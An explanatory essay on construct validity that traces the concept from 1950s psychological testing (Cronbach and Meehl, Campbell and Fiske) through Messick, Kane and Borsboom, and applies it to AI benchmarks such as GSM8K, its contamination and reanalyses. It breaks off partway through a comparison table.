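# Construct Validity: From Psychological Tests and Software Engineering to AI Benchmarks

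## What construct validity is and why benchmarks need it

Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement supports claims about something that nobody can measure directly. A ruler measures length directly, but researchers can only infer anxiety, intelligence, the maintainability of a program or the reasoning ability of a language model from what they observe, such as answers on a test. The thing they infer is called a *construct*, and the observation they infer it from is called an *indicator*. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote the classic statement of the idea in 1955. Researchers in software engineering, and later in AI, adopted it from psychology. In AI, the debate over construct validity is mostly about *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare systems.

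Suppose a language model answers 90% of a set of school mathematics questions correctly, and its developer announces that the model can reason. Even if the score is accurate, the developer's claim needs an argument connecting the score to reasoning. Construct validity concerns how well that argument holds up.

GSM8K is a real benchmark close to this case. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced it as a collection of about 8,500 human-written word problems and described it as useful for probing the "informal reasoning ability" of large language models. Each problem takes two to eight steps, mostly of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle school student should be able to solve them all. By June 2024, the top models scored above 95%, according to *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da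 et al., 2024). GSM8K is therefore of little use for ranking strong models now, but researchers have examined its validity from enough angles to make it a good example.

### From a goal to a claim

Several decisions lie between wanting to know whether a model can reason and announcing that it can.

| Link in the chain | In the school mathematics case |
|---|---|
| Theoretical goal | Find out whether the model can reason |
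| Definition | Reasoning means working through several dependent steps to a correct conclusion |
| Tasks | Word problems that take two to eight steps |
| Scoring | Compare the final number with an answer key |
| Score | 90% correct |
| Claim | The model can reason |

The choice of tasks, indicators and scoring rules is the *operationalisation* of the construct. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, use a shorter chain of phenomenon, task, metric and claim. For GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key. Wallach and colleagues, whose scheme *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) summarises, add a step at the top of the chain. They turn a loose *background concept* into a *systematised concept*, an explicit definition that designers can use to build and check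 a test. This step is useful because two developers can mean different things by "reasoning", in which case their scores do not measure the same thing.

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three things that announcements tend to conflate: a measurement (the system solves 15 of 20 olympiad problems), an evaluation, which interprets the measurement (the system is proficient in competition algebra), and a claim (the system reasons about mathematics as well as people do).

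### Where the chain breaks

As a working definition, a construct validity problem is a misalignment between a researcher's theoretical goals and either the measurement or the inference drawn from it. Construct validity is the alignment between them. It comes in degrees, so a benchmark with high construct validity has only a small misalignment.

Measurement can fail when a developer wants to learn about reasoning but the tasks capture something else, or only part of it. GSM8K is scored on the final number, and Cobbe and colleagues observe that some solutions reach the right number through flawed reasoning. Sound reasoning can also be marked wrong, because a model can set up a problem correctly and then multiply badly. The models made mistakes in simple calculations so often that Cobbe and colleagues gave them a calculator.

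Even if the tasks measured school mathematics very well, inferring that "the model can reason" would go too far, because people also reason about contracts, illnesses and other people's motives, which the tasks don't test. Salaudeen and colleagues make the same point with the International Mathematical Olympiad. A model that solves its problems can probably also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but concluding that it has expert human reasoning is a much larger inference, since such reasoning also involves common sense and adaptability. Similarly, Bean and colleagues find GSM8K itself generally valid for school mathematics, but its validity less clear when readers stretch "math problems" to "logical reasoning".

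Fixing a failure of measurement requires better tasks or scoring, while fixing a failure of inference may require only a more modest claim. Salaudeen and colleagues make this argument against critics who would discard a benchmark because it cannot support the most ambitious claim made from it.

### Two published definitions

Two works often used as references for construct validity in computing define it differently. *Construct Validity in Software Engineering* (Sjøberg and Bergersen, 2022) defines it as whether results at the operational level justify claims at the conceptual level. Their follow-up, *Improving the Reporting of Threats to Construct Validity* (2023), defines it as how adequately a concept is defined and how well the indicators represent that concept. The second definition explicitly covers the possibility that the concept is poorly defined, which the working definition emphasizes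 less. A developer who defines reasoning as "getting sums right" could align tasks, scores and claims with that definition and still have a poor measure of reasoning.

In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) wanted a benchmark to be a useful proxy for some real-world phenomenon. The first version of the paper defined validity as the extent to which the two correlate. This correlation can be calculated, but only with an independent measure of the phenomenon, and none is readily available for reasoning. A benchmark can also correlate with a phenomenon it doesn't measure. If newer models are better at nearly everything, their scores on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, will rise along with the quality of their translations, even though GSM8K doesn't test translation.

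The working definition condenses the concern these two works share, though its wording comes from neither. It is useful because it covers both the measurement and the inference drawn from it.

### The parts of a benchmark

A benchmark includes both questions and rules for presenting and scoring them. The *Best Practice* document (2026) from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which brings together nine countries and the European Union, provides useful terms for these parts. A *test item* is a single question or problem, and a *trial* is one attempt at it. *Task settings* determine how evaluators present the items and how the model may solve them, and *scoring settings* determine how an answer earns credit. Scoring open-ended answers usually relies on a *rubric*, a list of levels with explicit criteria for each. A metric, such as the percentage correct,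 turns the results into a score.

Each of these parts can change the score even if the model's ability to reason stays the same. Zhang and colleagues ran GSM8K with the LM Evaluation Harness, Biderman and colleagues' program for running benchmarks. They had to raise the answer limit from 256 to 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) because the default cut some models off mid-solution. The program also took the last number in each response as the answer, so a correct answer in an unexpected format could be marked wrong. When they had people extract such answers by hand for a subset of models, their findings did not change much, but they could not have known that without checking.

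Answer keys contain mistakes as well. One of the three sample problems that Cobbe and colleagues printed concerns a party with 36 sodas and six guests, of whom three drink three sodas each, two drink four each and one drinks five. The correct number left is 14, but the printed solution adds a stray 3 to the number drunk and arrives at 11, so a model that reasoned correctly would be marked wrong. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of their problems contain errors serious enough to spoil them. Errors at that rate hardly matter when a model scores 60%, but they matter a good deal when comparing two models that score 97% and 98%.

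The Network warns that deciding to automate grading creates pressure to choose constructs that a machine can score easily over the one that evaluators care about.

### Reliable and still invalid

*Reliability* is the consistency of a measurement when it is repeated. A measure can be highly reliable but not valid. For example, if a benchmark measured reasoning by counting the words in a model's answers, every count of the same answers would give the same total, but that total would be almost no evidence about reasoning. When people or models grade the answers, the corresponding check is *inter-rater reliability*, the consistency of the scoring process. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists this as a separate requirement alongside construct validity. Close agreement between graders doesn't establish validity, because they may share a bias, such as a preference for long answers.

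Less contrived cases have the same structure. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes a benchmark that gives the same score each time but systematically leaves out part of the construct it is meant to measure. Biderman and colleagues say their program exists to keep measurements consistent across runs and models "regardless of (construct) validity". That is a reasonable aim for infrastructure, since a score that changes from run to run is poor support for any claim. But a carefully reproduced result shows only that the measurement is reliable.

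### Underrepresentation, irrelevant variance and contamination

*Construct underrepresentation* occurs when a measure misses important parts of the construct. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam taken without calculators. Its writers choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A benchmark that reuses the questions has the same easy numbers, so a high score on it does not predict how well a language model will handle larger numbers, which these models have struggled with.

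*Construct-irrelevant variance* is the reverse problem, where scores differ because of something outside the construct. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that superficial fluency or wordiness can raise scores in studies of people who work with AI tools. A dispute over GSM8K is a more instructive example. In GSM-Symbolic, Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates, generated 50 variants of each with new names and numbers, and tested 25 models. Accuracy fell on the variants, and the researchers concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

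Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the models. They fitted a regression that predicts a correct answer from whether the question is an original or a variant, while allowing each template its own level of difficulty. Only 8 of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. They also discovered that the variants contained systematically larger numbers than the originals. To capture this they gave each question a number load,

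γ = Σ log₁₀(n),

which adds up the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers *n* in its text. A question with the numbers 3, 12 and 6 has a load of about 2.3, and multiplying each number by ten raises it to 5.3. Once γ entered the regression, the difference between originals and variants lost its significance for four of the eight models. For those four, at least part of what had looked like a failure of reasoning may have been trouble with bigger sums.

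The reanalysis does not prove that the other models reasoned well. A drop that is not statistically significant may still be real, particularly with only 100 templates, and the models were all fairly small and, by 2026, rather old. The interpretation also depends on how the construct is defined. Długosz and colleagues hold that arithmetic errors should not count as reasoning errors, which makes the size of the numbers a source of irrelevant variance. If the construct were school mathematics as a whole, it would include handling large numbers, and leaving them out would be underrepresentation, as in the AIME case. Scores alone are not enough to distinguish the two problems.

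Such findings also do not automatically apply to other models. Earlier work had reported that one added clause could cut accuracy on these problems by up to 65%. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied seven kinds of change, at increasing strength, to the same 100 problems. Irrelevant context caused a collapse only in GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and changes in format and wording had little effect on the stronger models.

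*Contamination* is the presence of test items, or close relatives of them, in a model's training data. It produces irrelevant variance because a model may recall an answer that it was supposed to work out. To look for contamination, Zhang and colleagues commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that people wrote in the style of GSM8K without help from any language model. The new problems closely matched the old ones, since annotators who tried to pick the one new problem out of five succeeded 21.83% of the time, against 20% for guessing.

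Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. The drop was most consistent in the Phi and Mistral families, while the leading models of the time showed little or none. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, which suggests partial memorisation, although the relationship was moderate (r² = 0.36). Phi-2, a small model whose accuracy fell by 6%, still solved more than half of the new problems, so its GSM8K score overstated an ability that it did have.

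### What depends on the scores

Regulators have begun to attach consequences to benchmarks. Salaudeen and colleagues point to Article 51 of the EU AI Act, which refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. Developers of models in the higher class have considerably more obligations. If a benchmark doesn't measure the risk, the classification has little basis. Developers also use scores to decide where to spend money and further training, and when a benchmark measures the wrong thing, that training can raise scores without improving the ability they care about. People who only pick a benchmark from a list can be misled too. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calls some benchmarks traps because their stated goals match what users want but they measure a different construct.

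Official guidance is recent. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for supporting validity "are only beginning to emerge". In its document, which followed in July, the Network tells evaluators to define what they are measuring before they run anything and to acknowledge which aspects they have excluded.

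Some uses of a benchmark need much less evidence. A school that wants software to solve homework problems like those in GSM8K is interested in a directly observable outcome, which Salaudeen and colleagues call a *criterion*. The school has to check that the test problems cover the homework and that the results carry over to its own pupils' worksheets, but it doesn't have to consider what reasoning is. It does have to consider this if it takes the same score as evidence that the software can follow an argument, and on that basis lets the software explain to a pupil where a proof went wrong.

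## The 1950s: how psychologists defined and tested construct validity

After the Second World War, schools, hospitals and employers in the United States used tests of ability, interests and personality on a large scale, but psychologists often had no accepted standard to check a test against. In 1950, the American Psychological Association appointed a committee to specify what researchers should investigate before anyone published a test.

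Until then, psychologists had usually judged a test by comparing its results with some outcome. According to *Tracing the evolution of validity in educational measurement*, from the 1920s they described a test as valid for any criterion it estimated accurately. This works for a test meant to predict grades or sales, but not for an inkblot test meant to reveal latent hostility, because nobody has a record of people's latent hostility to compare the results with. The committee wrote that for many ideas in clinical psychology, it was hard to find any criterion at all, even an imperfect one.

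The committee published its *Technical Recommendations* in 1954. *History of the Standards* lists it as the earliest of six guides to developing and using tests. *Much Ado about Test Standards in Postwar US Psychology* (Kindel, 2022) examines an encounter between Lee Cronbach, who chaired the committee, and the personality psychologist Gordon Allport. An early draft had criticised Allport's questionnaire, the Study of Values, because a high "theoretical" score was supposed to show that people pursued truth by rational means, but the questions only established that they approved of clear thinking. The final version omitted this criticism after Allport complained.

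### Four types of validity

The committee distinguished four types of validity, and *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explained how the types differ. Paul Meehl had helped formulate the idea of construct validity in a subcommittee on projective techniques, which are tests that ask people to respond to ambiguous material such as inkblots.

| Type | What the researcher does | Example |
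|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Compares scores with a criterion measured later | A test with blocks that predicts how well applicants will do a job |
| Concurrent | Compares scores with a criterion measured at about the same time | A multiple-choice spelling test that replaces dictation |
| Content | Shows that the items are a fair sample of a defined domain | A spelling test that samples the list of words pupils had to learn |
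| Construct | Gathers evidence for interpreting scores as a measure of an attribute that no criterion or domain fully defines | A questionnaire that is meant to measure anxiety |

Predictive and concurrent validity both depend on a criterion, so they can be combined as *criterion validity*. The employer in the table cares about applicants' skill with blocks only as a predictor of something useful. With content validity, the tester cares about the tested behaviour itself, and with construct validity, about a quality that supposedly lies behind it.

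One test may need several kinds of evidence. The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a personality questionnaire, began as a way to distinguish groups of psychiatric patients from other people, which called for evidence of concurrent validity. Clinicians later used its scores to describe personalities, which called for a different kind of evidence. Cronbach and Meehl therefore wrote, "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

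### When the criterion is no better than the test

A researcher who lacks a good criterion won't necessarily solve the problem by looking harder for one. Cronbach and Meehl illustrated this with a psychologist who suspects that people who count the dots in a certain figure are compulsively rigid, and who uses a psychiatrist's ratings of rigidity as the criterion. One patient doesn't count the dots, but the psychiatrist has rated him as rigid. When asked why, the psychiatrist says the patient was rather easy-going but did lean over to straighten a crooked desk blotter. Counting dots may be as good a sign of rigidity as straightening a blotter, so there is no reason to trust the rating over the test.

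Sometimes a measure replaces the criterion that first justified it. People originally judged temperature by touch, and they came to trust the mercury thermometer partly because its readings matched those judgments. The thermometer later replaced touch as the standard because observers agreed well on its readings, samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading, and the kinetic theory of heat eventually explained why mercury expands.

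Cronbach and Meehl saw the same development in intelligence testing. Psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's scale because its results tended to agree with teachers' judgements of their pupils. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that the child was stupid, psychologists would trust the test and ask what was holding the child back or misleading the teachers. The comparison is too generous to the intelligence test, because psychologists had no theory of intelligence comparable to the kinetic theory.

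### From one correlation to a construct

Their main example is a hypothetical test, X, whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely two measures rise and fall together.) If the researcher only wants to predict sweating, that figure and a description of the study are enough. If the researcher claims that X measures proneness to anxiety, other explanations for the correlation matter too. X might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would also be upset to fail.

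Cronbach and Meehl then supplied more results. Scores on X correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, at 0.55 with how much painful electric shocks impair a person's thinking, and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale. Patients with a diagnosed anxiety state score higher on average than people with depression, people without a diagnosis and people with a psychopathic personality. X has almost no correlation with social class, career aims or values, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation. The researcher can be fairly confident that X measures anxiety, provided the current theory of anxiety explains the correlations that appeared and doesn't predict any that failed to appear.

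Cronbach and Meehl called such a theory a *nomological network*, meaning an interlocking system of laws. Some laws relate observations to each other (in the example, students who sweat when threatened with failure in psychology also tend to sweat when threatened with failure in mathematics). Others relate a construct to observations (anxious people sweat more under threat) or to another construct (anxiety weakens concentration). At least some of the laws must involve observations so that the theory can be tested. The construct gets its meaning from its place in the network, so learning more about anxiety means adding laws or making the existing ones more definite. The network also explains how two different procedures can measure the same thing. For example, physicists use different methods to measure the heat of the sun and of a gas in a laboratory, and their theory justifies calling both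 results "temperature".

People who use a construct also have to accept roughly the same network. One psychologist may take aggressiveness to mean attacking others, while a second also includes repressed hostility. The same evidence could then convince the second that a test measures aggressiveness and convince the first that it does not. The proponent of a test must therefore state the theory clearly enough for others to reject it.

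Psychology rarely met that standard. Cronbach and Meehl conceded that its laws were crude and only partly explicit, and that psychologists did not yet know exactly what anxiety was. Denny Borsboom later objected that psychology had no real nomological networks to base validity on. Researchers have recently tried to build such networks for language models.

High scorers on the MMPI's scale for "psychopathic deviate" tendencies included Minnesota hunters who had carelessly shot someone, professional actors, and high school students whose classmates considered them irresponsible. Cronbach and Meehl argued that any clinician who knew the scale would have guessed these results, and that the results supported the scale because they were so diverse. The diversity is impressive, but a clinician's ability to guess results is weaker evidence than a prediction from an explicit theory, which Cronbach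 and Meehl themselves demanded.

### Evidence for and against

Besides correlating a test with other tests, researchers can compare how groups score on it. Louis Thurstone and Ernest Chave supported their scale of attitudes toward the church by showing that church members and people who did not attend scored differently. No overlap between the groups' scores would have been a bad sign, because some people attend without enthusiasm and some enthusiastic people don't attend. Likewise, Cronbach and Meehl would have distrusted an intelligence test item that correlated at 0.95 with age among schoolchildren.

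Researchers have to interpret correlations among a test's items in the same way. If dominance is a general tendency, answers to questions about dominant behaviour should correlate with each other, but for another construct, strong correlations might count against the test. One study found that scores on a data-interpretation test depended heavily on a habit of choosing "probably true" over "certainly true" regardless of the question's subject, which is a source of construct-irrelevant variance.

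Changes in scores can also help show what a test measures. If coaching improves pupils' schoolwork as well as their scores, the higher scores reflect a real improvement, but if only the scores rise, the test is a poor measure of intellectual functioning. Watching people take the test can help too. If many students get a mathematics question wrong because they misread it, a low score doesn't mean what the tester assumed.

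Cronbach and Meehl doubted that anyone could combine all this into one validity coefficient, but they showed how to set limits. The square of a correlation gives the share of variance, or differences in scores, that two measures have in common. Suppose that creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a test of creativity correlates at 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Then at least 16% of the reliable variance in the creativity test has nothing to do with creativity, so at most 84% can reflect it. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory task that requires some creativity, the lower limit is 36%, though this is tentative because the test and the task may share something irrelevant. Only further studies could narrow this very wide range.

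### When a prediction fails

Suppose that students with high scores on test X had not sweated more than others when told they had failed. X might not measure anxiety, or it might measure anxiety while the theory is wrong to predict that anxious people sweat more under threat. The study may also have been flawed, for example because the students didn't believe they had failed.

The failed prediction alone doesn't show which of these is true, so researchers must weigh the evidence for each part of the argument. If many other studies support the theory, they should suspect the test. If the test has a long record of successful predictions, they may reasonably revise the theory. In 1955, most cases in psychology were somewhere between these two.

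This freedom to decide where the fault lies makes it easy to protect a favourite test. Cronbach and Meehl tried to limit this by requiring researchers who rescore the test or modify the theory to check the new version on data that did not suggest the change. They also thought that a claim could not survive repeated negative results. They allowed people who use tests much less freedom than researchers. For users, the burden of proof is on the test, and an essentially negative result from a proper study of a published test should discourage them from using it until someone resolves the conflict.

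### Convergent and discriminant validity

Cronbach and Meehl described the logic of validation without giving researchers a procedure to follow. According to Trochim's *The Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske devised their matrix partly to provide one. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), they required that independent methods of measuring the same trait agree (*convergent validity*) and that measures of different traits not agree too closely (*discriminant validity*). For example, a test of social intelligence lacks discriminant validity if it ranks people just as an ordinary intelligence test does, because it isn't measuring anything new.

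Independence matters because a method can produce agreement by itself. In 1920 Edward Thorndike noticed that ratings of teachers' intelligence and of their voices correlated at 0.63, which seemed unreasonably high. He suspected a *halo effect*, in which a rater's general impression of a person influences every rating. But with only one method, he could not rule out that intelligent teachers really do have better voices. Campbell and Fiske addressed this by measuring at least two traits with at least two methods and comparing all the correlations.

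In this invented example, a researcher measures persistence and sociability in a large group of pupils, using a questionnaire that the pupils fill in and ratings by their teachers. The numbers in parentheses are reliabilities.

| | Persistence, questionnaire | Sociability, questionnaire | Persistence, teacher | Sociability, teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence, questionnaire | (0.85) | | | |
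| Sociability, questionnaire | 0.60 | (0.85) | | |
| Persistence, teacher | 0.35 | 0.10 | (0.85) | |
| Sociability, teacher | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.60 | (0.85) |

The two measures of persistence correlate at 0.35, as do the two measures of sociability, which is some evidence of convergence. These correlations also exceed the 0.10 between measures that share neither trait nor method. Campbell and Fiske considered this a minimal requirement, though published tests often failed it. However, different traits correlate at 0.60 when measured by the same method. A pupil's persistence score on the questionnaire therefore predicts their sociability score on the questionnaire better than it predicts the teacher's rating of their persistence.

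The traits alone cannot produce this pattern. If each score reflected only the trait plus random error, the two measures of persistence would correlate at about 0.85, the most that their reliabilities allow, and no pair of different traits could correlate more strongly. The clearest evidence of a method effect is that the correlation between persistence and sociability is 0.60 in one case and 0.10 in the other, when the cases differ mainly in whether the two measures share a method. Perhaps some pupils describe themselves favourably on every question, and teachers rate their favourites highly on every trait.

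We can roughly estimate the size of the effect by assuming that each score is the sum of independent parts, and that each part accounts for the same share of the variance in all four measures. A part common to all the measures accounts for 0.10 of the variance. The trait adds 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25, the method adds 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50, and the remaining 0.15 is random error. On these assumptions, the method accounts for twice as much of the variance as the trait does.

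Real matrices were often no better. In one study that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed, people's attitudes toward their fathers and their bosses correlated at 0.64 when both were measured by interview, but interview and checklist measures of attitudes toward the boss correlated at −0.10. The 0.64 was therefore weak evidence of a general attitude toward authority. In another study, students' ratings of a fellow student's intelligence correlated at 0.66 with their ratings of that student's effort. The intelligence ratings correlated just as strongly with an objective measure of effort as with one of intelligence, at 0.46.

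Campbell and Fiske found a more encouraging case among 124 trainee clinical psychologists, who rated themselves and the teammates they had lived with for six days. Self-ratings of assertiveness correlated at 0.46 with teammates' ratings of assertiveness, among the highest such correlations for the 22 traits. But self-rated assertiveness correlated slightly more strongly, at 0.48, with teammates' ratings of talkativeness.

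*Psychological Test Adaptation and Development* notes that many researchers now drop the comparison and treat a strong correlation between two tests of the same construct as convergent evidence by itself. In the invented matrix, a correlation of 0.60 links two different traits, but it would look strong to anyone who didn't know that.

### Allowing for random error

Random error lowers correlations, so two tests may appear to disagree only because each is imprecise. Charles Spearman had published a formula for this in 1904, which Schumacker, in *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients*, gives in modern notation. It amounts to

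observed r = true r × √(reliability of x × reliability of y),

where *r* is a correlation and reliability is the share of variance that random error doesn't explain. If two constructs correlate at 0.9 and their tests have reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, the observed correlation will be about 0.9 × √0.56, or 0.67. Dividing an observed correlation by the square root reverses the process and gives an estimate of the true one.

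The correction can show whether unreliability alone explains a low correlation. Campbell and Fiske reprinted a 1934 study of schoolchildren in which classmates' ratings of honesty correlated at only 0.12 with honesty scores on a word-association test. The ratings had a reliability of 0.80, but the test's was only 0.38. Correcting for the unreliability of both raises the correlation to about 0.22, which is still far too low for two measures of the same trait.

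The formula does not remove method effects, because they are systematic. In the invented matrix, it raises the 0.35 to 0.41 and the 0.60 to 0.71, so the problem remains. Schumacker adds that correcting a correlation does not make either test more precise or better at predicting anything. A corrected value above 1 indicates that the errors were not random.

Psychologists have since developed statistical models that try to separate trait, method and error. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, report that the model closest to Campbell and Fiske's reasoning often fails to give a usable solution, even on simulated data built to suit it. They prefer to apply the original comparisons to correlations between latent factors, each estimated from several questions, which removes random error at the start. They demonstrated this on 18,047 cases from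 an international study of mathematics and science students.

### What the correlations leave open

A matrix can only separate the effects of methods that the researcher varied. Campbell and Fiske discussed a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge that used both verbal and pictorial questions. Philip Vernon estimated that 61% of the systematic variance was common to all four combinations of subject and question form, while the verbal or pictorial form accounted for about 21% and the subject for about 11%. The common part might reflect workshop experience, which the test was meant to measure. But all the questions were multiple choice, so it might equally reflect skill with that format, or how hard people tried. Campbell and Fiske concluded that only more varied methods and traits could distinguish these explanations.

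What counts as a method also depends partly on the researcher's purpose. A tendency to agree with every statement distorts the results of a questionnaire about politics, but a researcher studying acquiescence wants to measure that tendency. Marsh and colleagues therefore treat both dimensions of the matrix as potentially meaningful. In their data the second dimension is the school subject, and a difference between a pupil's interest in physics and in biology shouldn't be treated as error.

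If two methods of measuring a trait disagree, one or both may be bad, or the supposed trait may not be a single thing. Discriminant validity can never be fully established, because showing that a measure of social poise differs from a measure of artistic interests doesn't show that it differs from a measure of leadership. The choice of people also affects the results. A group whose members are nearly equal in persistence will produce low correlations between tests of persistence, even when the tests are good.

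Correlations also ignore the overall level of the scores. If coaching added ten points to every pupil's result on one test, every figure in the matrix would stay the same, so a researcher who looked only at the matrix could not tell that the scores were too high.

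## 1989 to 2013: the dispute over what validity is

In 1966 the professional guidelines on testing merged predictive and concurrent validity, which left three types: content, criterion and construct. Testers tended to pick one, with one camp relying on content validity for achievement tests and another on predictive correlations for selection tests. Shepard (1993), in *Evaluating Test Validity*, recounts that in 1980 the psychologist Robert Guion called the types a "holy trinity" because testers had come to treat them as something like religious orthodoxy.

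Three accounts of validity later competed to replace this arrangement. They differ on whether validity belongs to tests or to interpretations of scores, whether it requires the construct to exist, and whether the consequences of testing count toward it.

### An admission test as the example

Shepard collected evidence on the Scholastic Aptitude Test (SAT), which American universities used to select students. According to its technical manual, "aptitude" meant general readiness for college work, not innate ability. The test covered verbal and mathematical reasoning that pupils develop at school. Most of the figures are from the 1980s and the test has changed since, but the figures are detailed enough to show how the accounts differ.

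Across 685 institutions, SAT scores had an average correlation of 0.42 with first-year college grades, slightly lower than the 0.48 for high school grades. Adding SAT scores to high school grades raised the correlation by only about 0.06 to 0.08. Starting from 0.48, that would increase the share of variance explained from 23% to about 30%. The critics James Crouse and Dale Trusheim wanted universities to drop the SAT or replace it with tests of school subjects.

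When researchers used one equation to predict everyone's college grades, women earned higher grades than their test scores predicted, and African American students on average earned lower ones. Critics also complained that expensive coaching raised scores and that preparing for the test pushed schools towards vocabulary drill.

### Messick's unified view

In *Validity*, Messick (1987) argued that construct validity is the only type of validity and that it requires many kinds of evidence. According to Shepard, Messick's 1989 chapter became the most cited reference on the subject.

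A good reason to unify the types of validity is that a correlation with a criterion does not show why the correlation exists. Guion gave the example of an assembly line where arm length correlated with packing speed only because the examiners had seated people at an arbitrary distance from the materials. An employer who looked only at the correlation would start hiring people with long arms. Judging whether a correlation justifies using a test therefore requires construct validation, which means finding out what the scores mean.

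Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, a shorter restatement from 1995, described validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support both the interpretation of scores and the actions people take because of them. He divided the judgement into four parts, which for the SAT would look like this:

| | Interpreting the scores | Using the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Do they reflect verbal and mathematical reasoning? | Does that reasoning matter at university, and do the scores help to select students? |
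| Consequences | What does the word "aptitude" imply about people who score low? | What happens to applicants and schools when admission depends on the test? |

Evidence about what the scores mean belongs in all four cells of Messick's table. Messick also listed six aspects of validity to check: the content of the test, its correlations with other measures, whether people use the intended reasoning when they answer, whether the scoring matches the structure of the construct, whether results generalise to other tasks and groups, and the consequences of using the test.

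Messick held that bad consequences count against a test's validity only when a flaw in the test causes them. If applicants from poor schools get low mathematics scores because they weren't taught enough mathematics, the scores may be accurate, and the problem is one of social policy. The test is at fault if their scores are low because the questions use needlessly difficult English. Messick called this *construct-irrelevant difficulty*, a form of construct-irrelevant variance.

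On this view, each interpretation or use of SAT scores must be judged separately. The evidence for reading the scores as a measure of reasoning learned at school is much stronger than the evidence for reading them as a measure of innate talent, or for using the same equation to predict men's and women's grades.

### Kane's argument from score to decision

In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane (2013) also applied validity to interpretations and uses, but he gave testers a procedure. They should first write out the claims they base on the scores as an argument that starts with a person's answers and ends with a decision. They should then check whether the argument is coherent and complete and whether each assumption is plausible.

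His example from 1992, which Shepard reproduces, is an algebra test that sends students either to calculus or to a remedial course. It depends on seven assumptions:

1. The calculus course makes heavy use of certain algebra skills.
2. The test covers those skills.
3. Scores would be similar with other questions and on other occasions.
4. Nothing systematically distorts the scores.
5. The college has a suitable measure of success in calculus.
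6. The remedial course teaches the missing skills.
7. Students who are already good at algebra would gain little from the remedial course.

Shepard points out that no amount of evidence for the first three can make up for a lack of evidence for the fifth and sixth. Even if the test measured algebra perfectly, sending students to a remedial course that taught them nothing would waste their time.

A similar argument for an admission test would assume that scores are stable, they reflect reasoning more than coaching, such reasoning helps students in their first year, scores predict grades for all groups of applicants, and selecting by score gives the university better students at an acceptable cost. The correlation of 0.42 supports the general claim that scores predict grades, but the results for women count against using one equation for all applicants. Crouse and Trusheim challenged the last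 assumption. Shepard replied that their regressions could not settle the question, because admissions officers do not follow a regression equation when they use scores.

A university can also limit itself to the more modest claim that scores predict grades. It then needs little evidence about what the scores measure, although it still has to defend the decisions it bases on them. The claim must be definite, because Kane did not accept a poorly defined interpretation or use as valid.

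### Borsboom's causal account

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, proposed a much narrower definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if that attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. By this definition, the SAT is a valid measure of reasoning ability if some applicants score higher than others because they reason better.

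Borsboom's 2003 doctoral dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, contains the fullest version of the argument. Unlike correlation, measurement has a direction, from the world to the instrument. Height and weight correlate at about 0.80, but a bathroom scale does not measure height. Even if the loudness of thunder correlates perfectly with the intensity of the lightning, because both depend on the size and distance of the discharge, measuring one is not measuring the other.

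Borsboom also separated validity, a property of a test, from validation, the work researchers do to find out whether a test has that property. A test can be valid before anyone has shown that it is, just as a statement can be true before anyone has proved it. Validity in this sense does not come in degrees, because a test either measures something or doesn't. Random error and bias affect how well a valid test measures it.

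Borsboom's account of validity excludes tests meant for prediction or selection unless someone also claims that they measure an attribute. Universities want to know how useful the SAT is for admission, but Hathcoat (2013), in *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment*, concludes that this usefulness would fall outside validity under Borsboom's account.

The causal definition is also easier to satisfy than it sounds. Borsboom accepted that IQ tests are valid for motivation, dyslexia and reading ability as well as for intelligence, because all of these can cause differences in scores. Likewise, the SAT would be valid for reasoning even if reasoning had a small effect on scores and coaching had a large one, though most people expect more from a test described as valid.

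### Where the verdicts differ

The following table applies the three accounts to four findings about an admission test. The last two findings are hypothetical.

| Finding | Messick | Kane | Borsboom and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores correlate with first-year grades | Evidence of usefulness, and some evidence of meaning | Supports one assumption in the argument | Concerns prediction, which is a separate matter |
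| Women do better than one common equation predicts | Lowers validity for this use if the test misses something relevant or adds something irrelevant | Undermines the argument unless the university changes the equation | May indicate bias, but a biased test can be valid |
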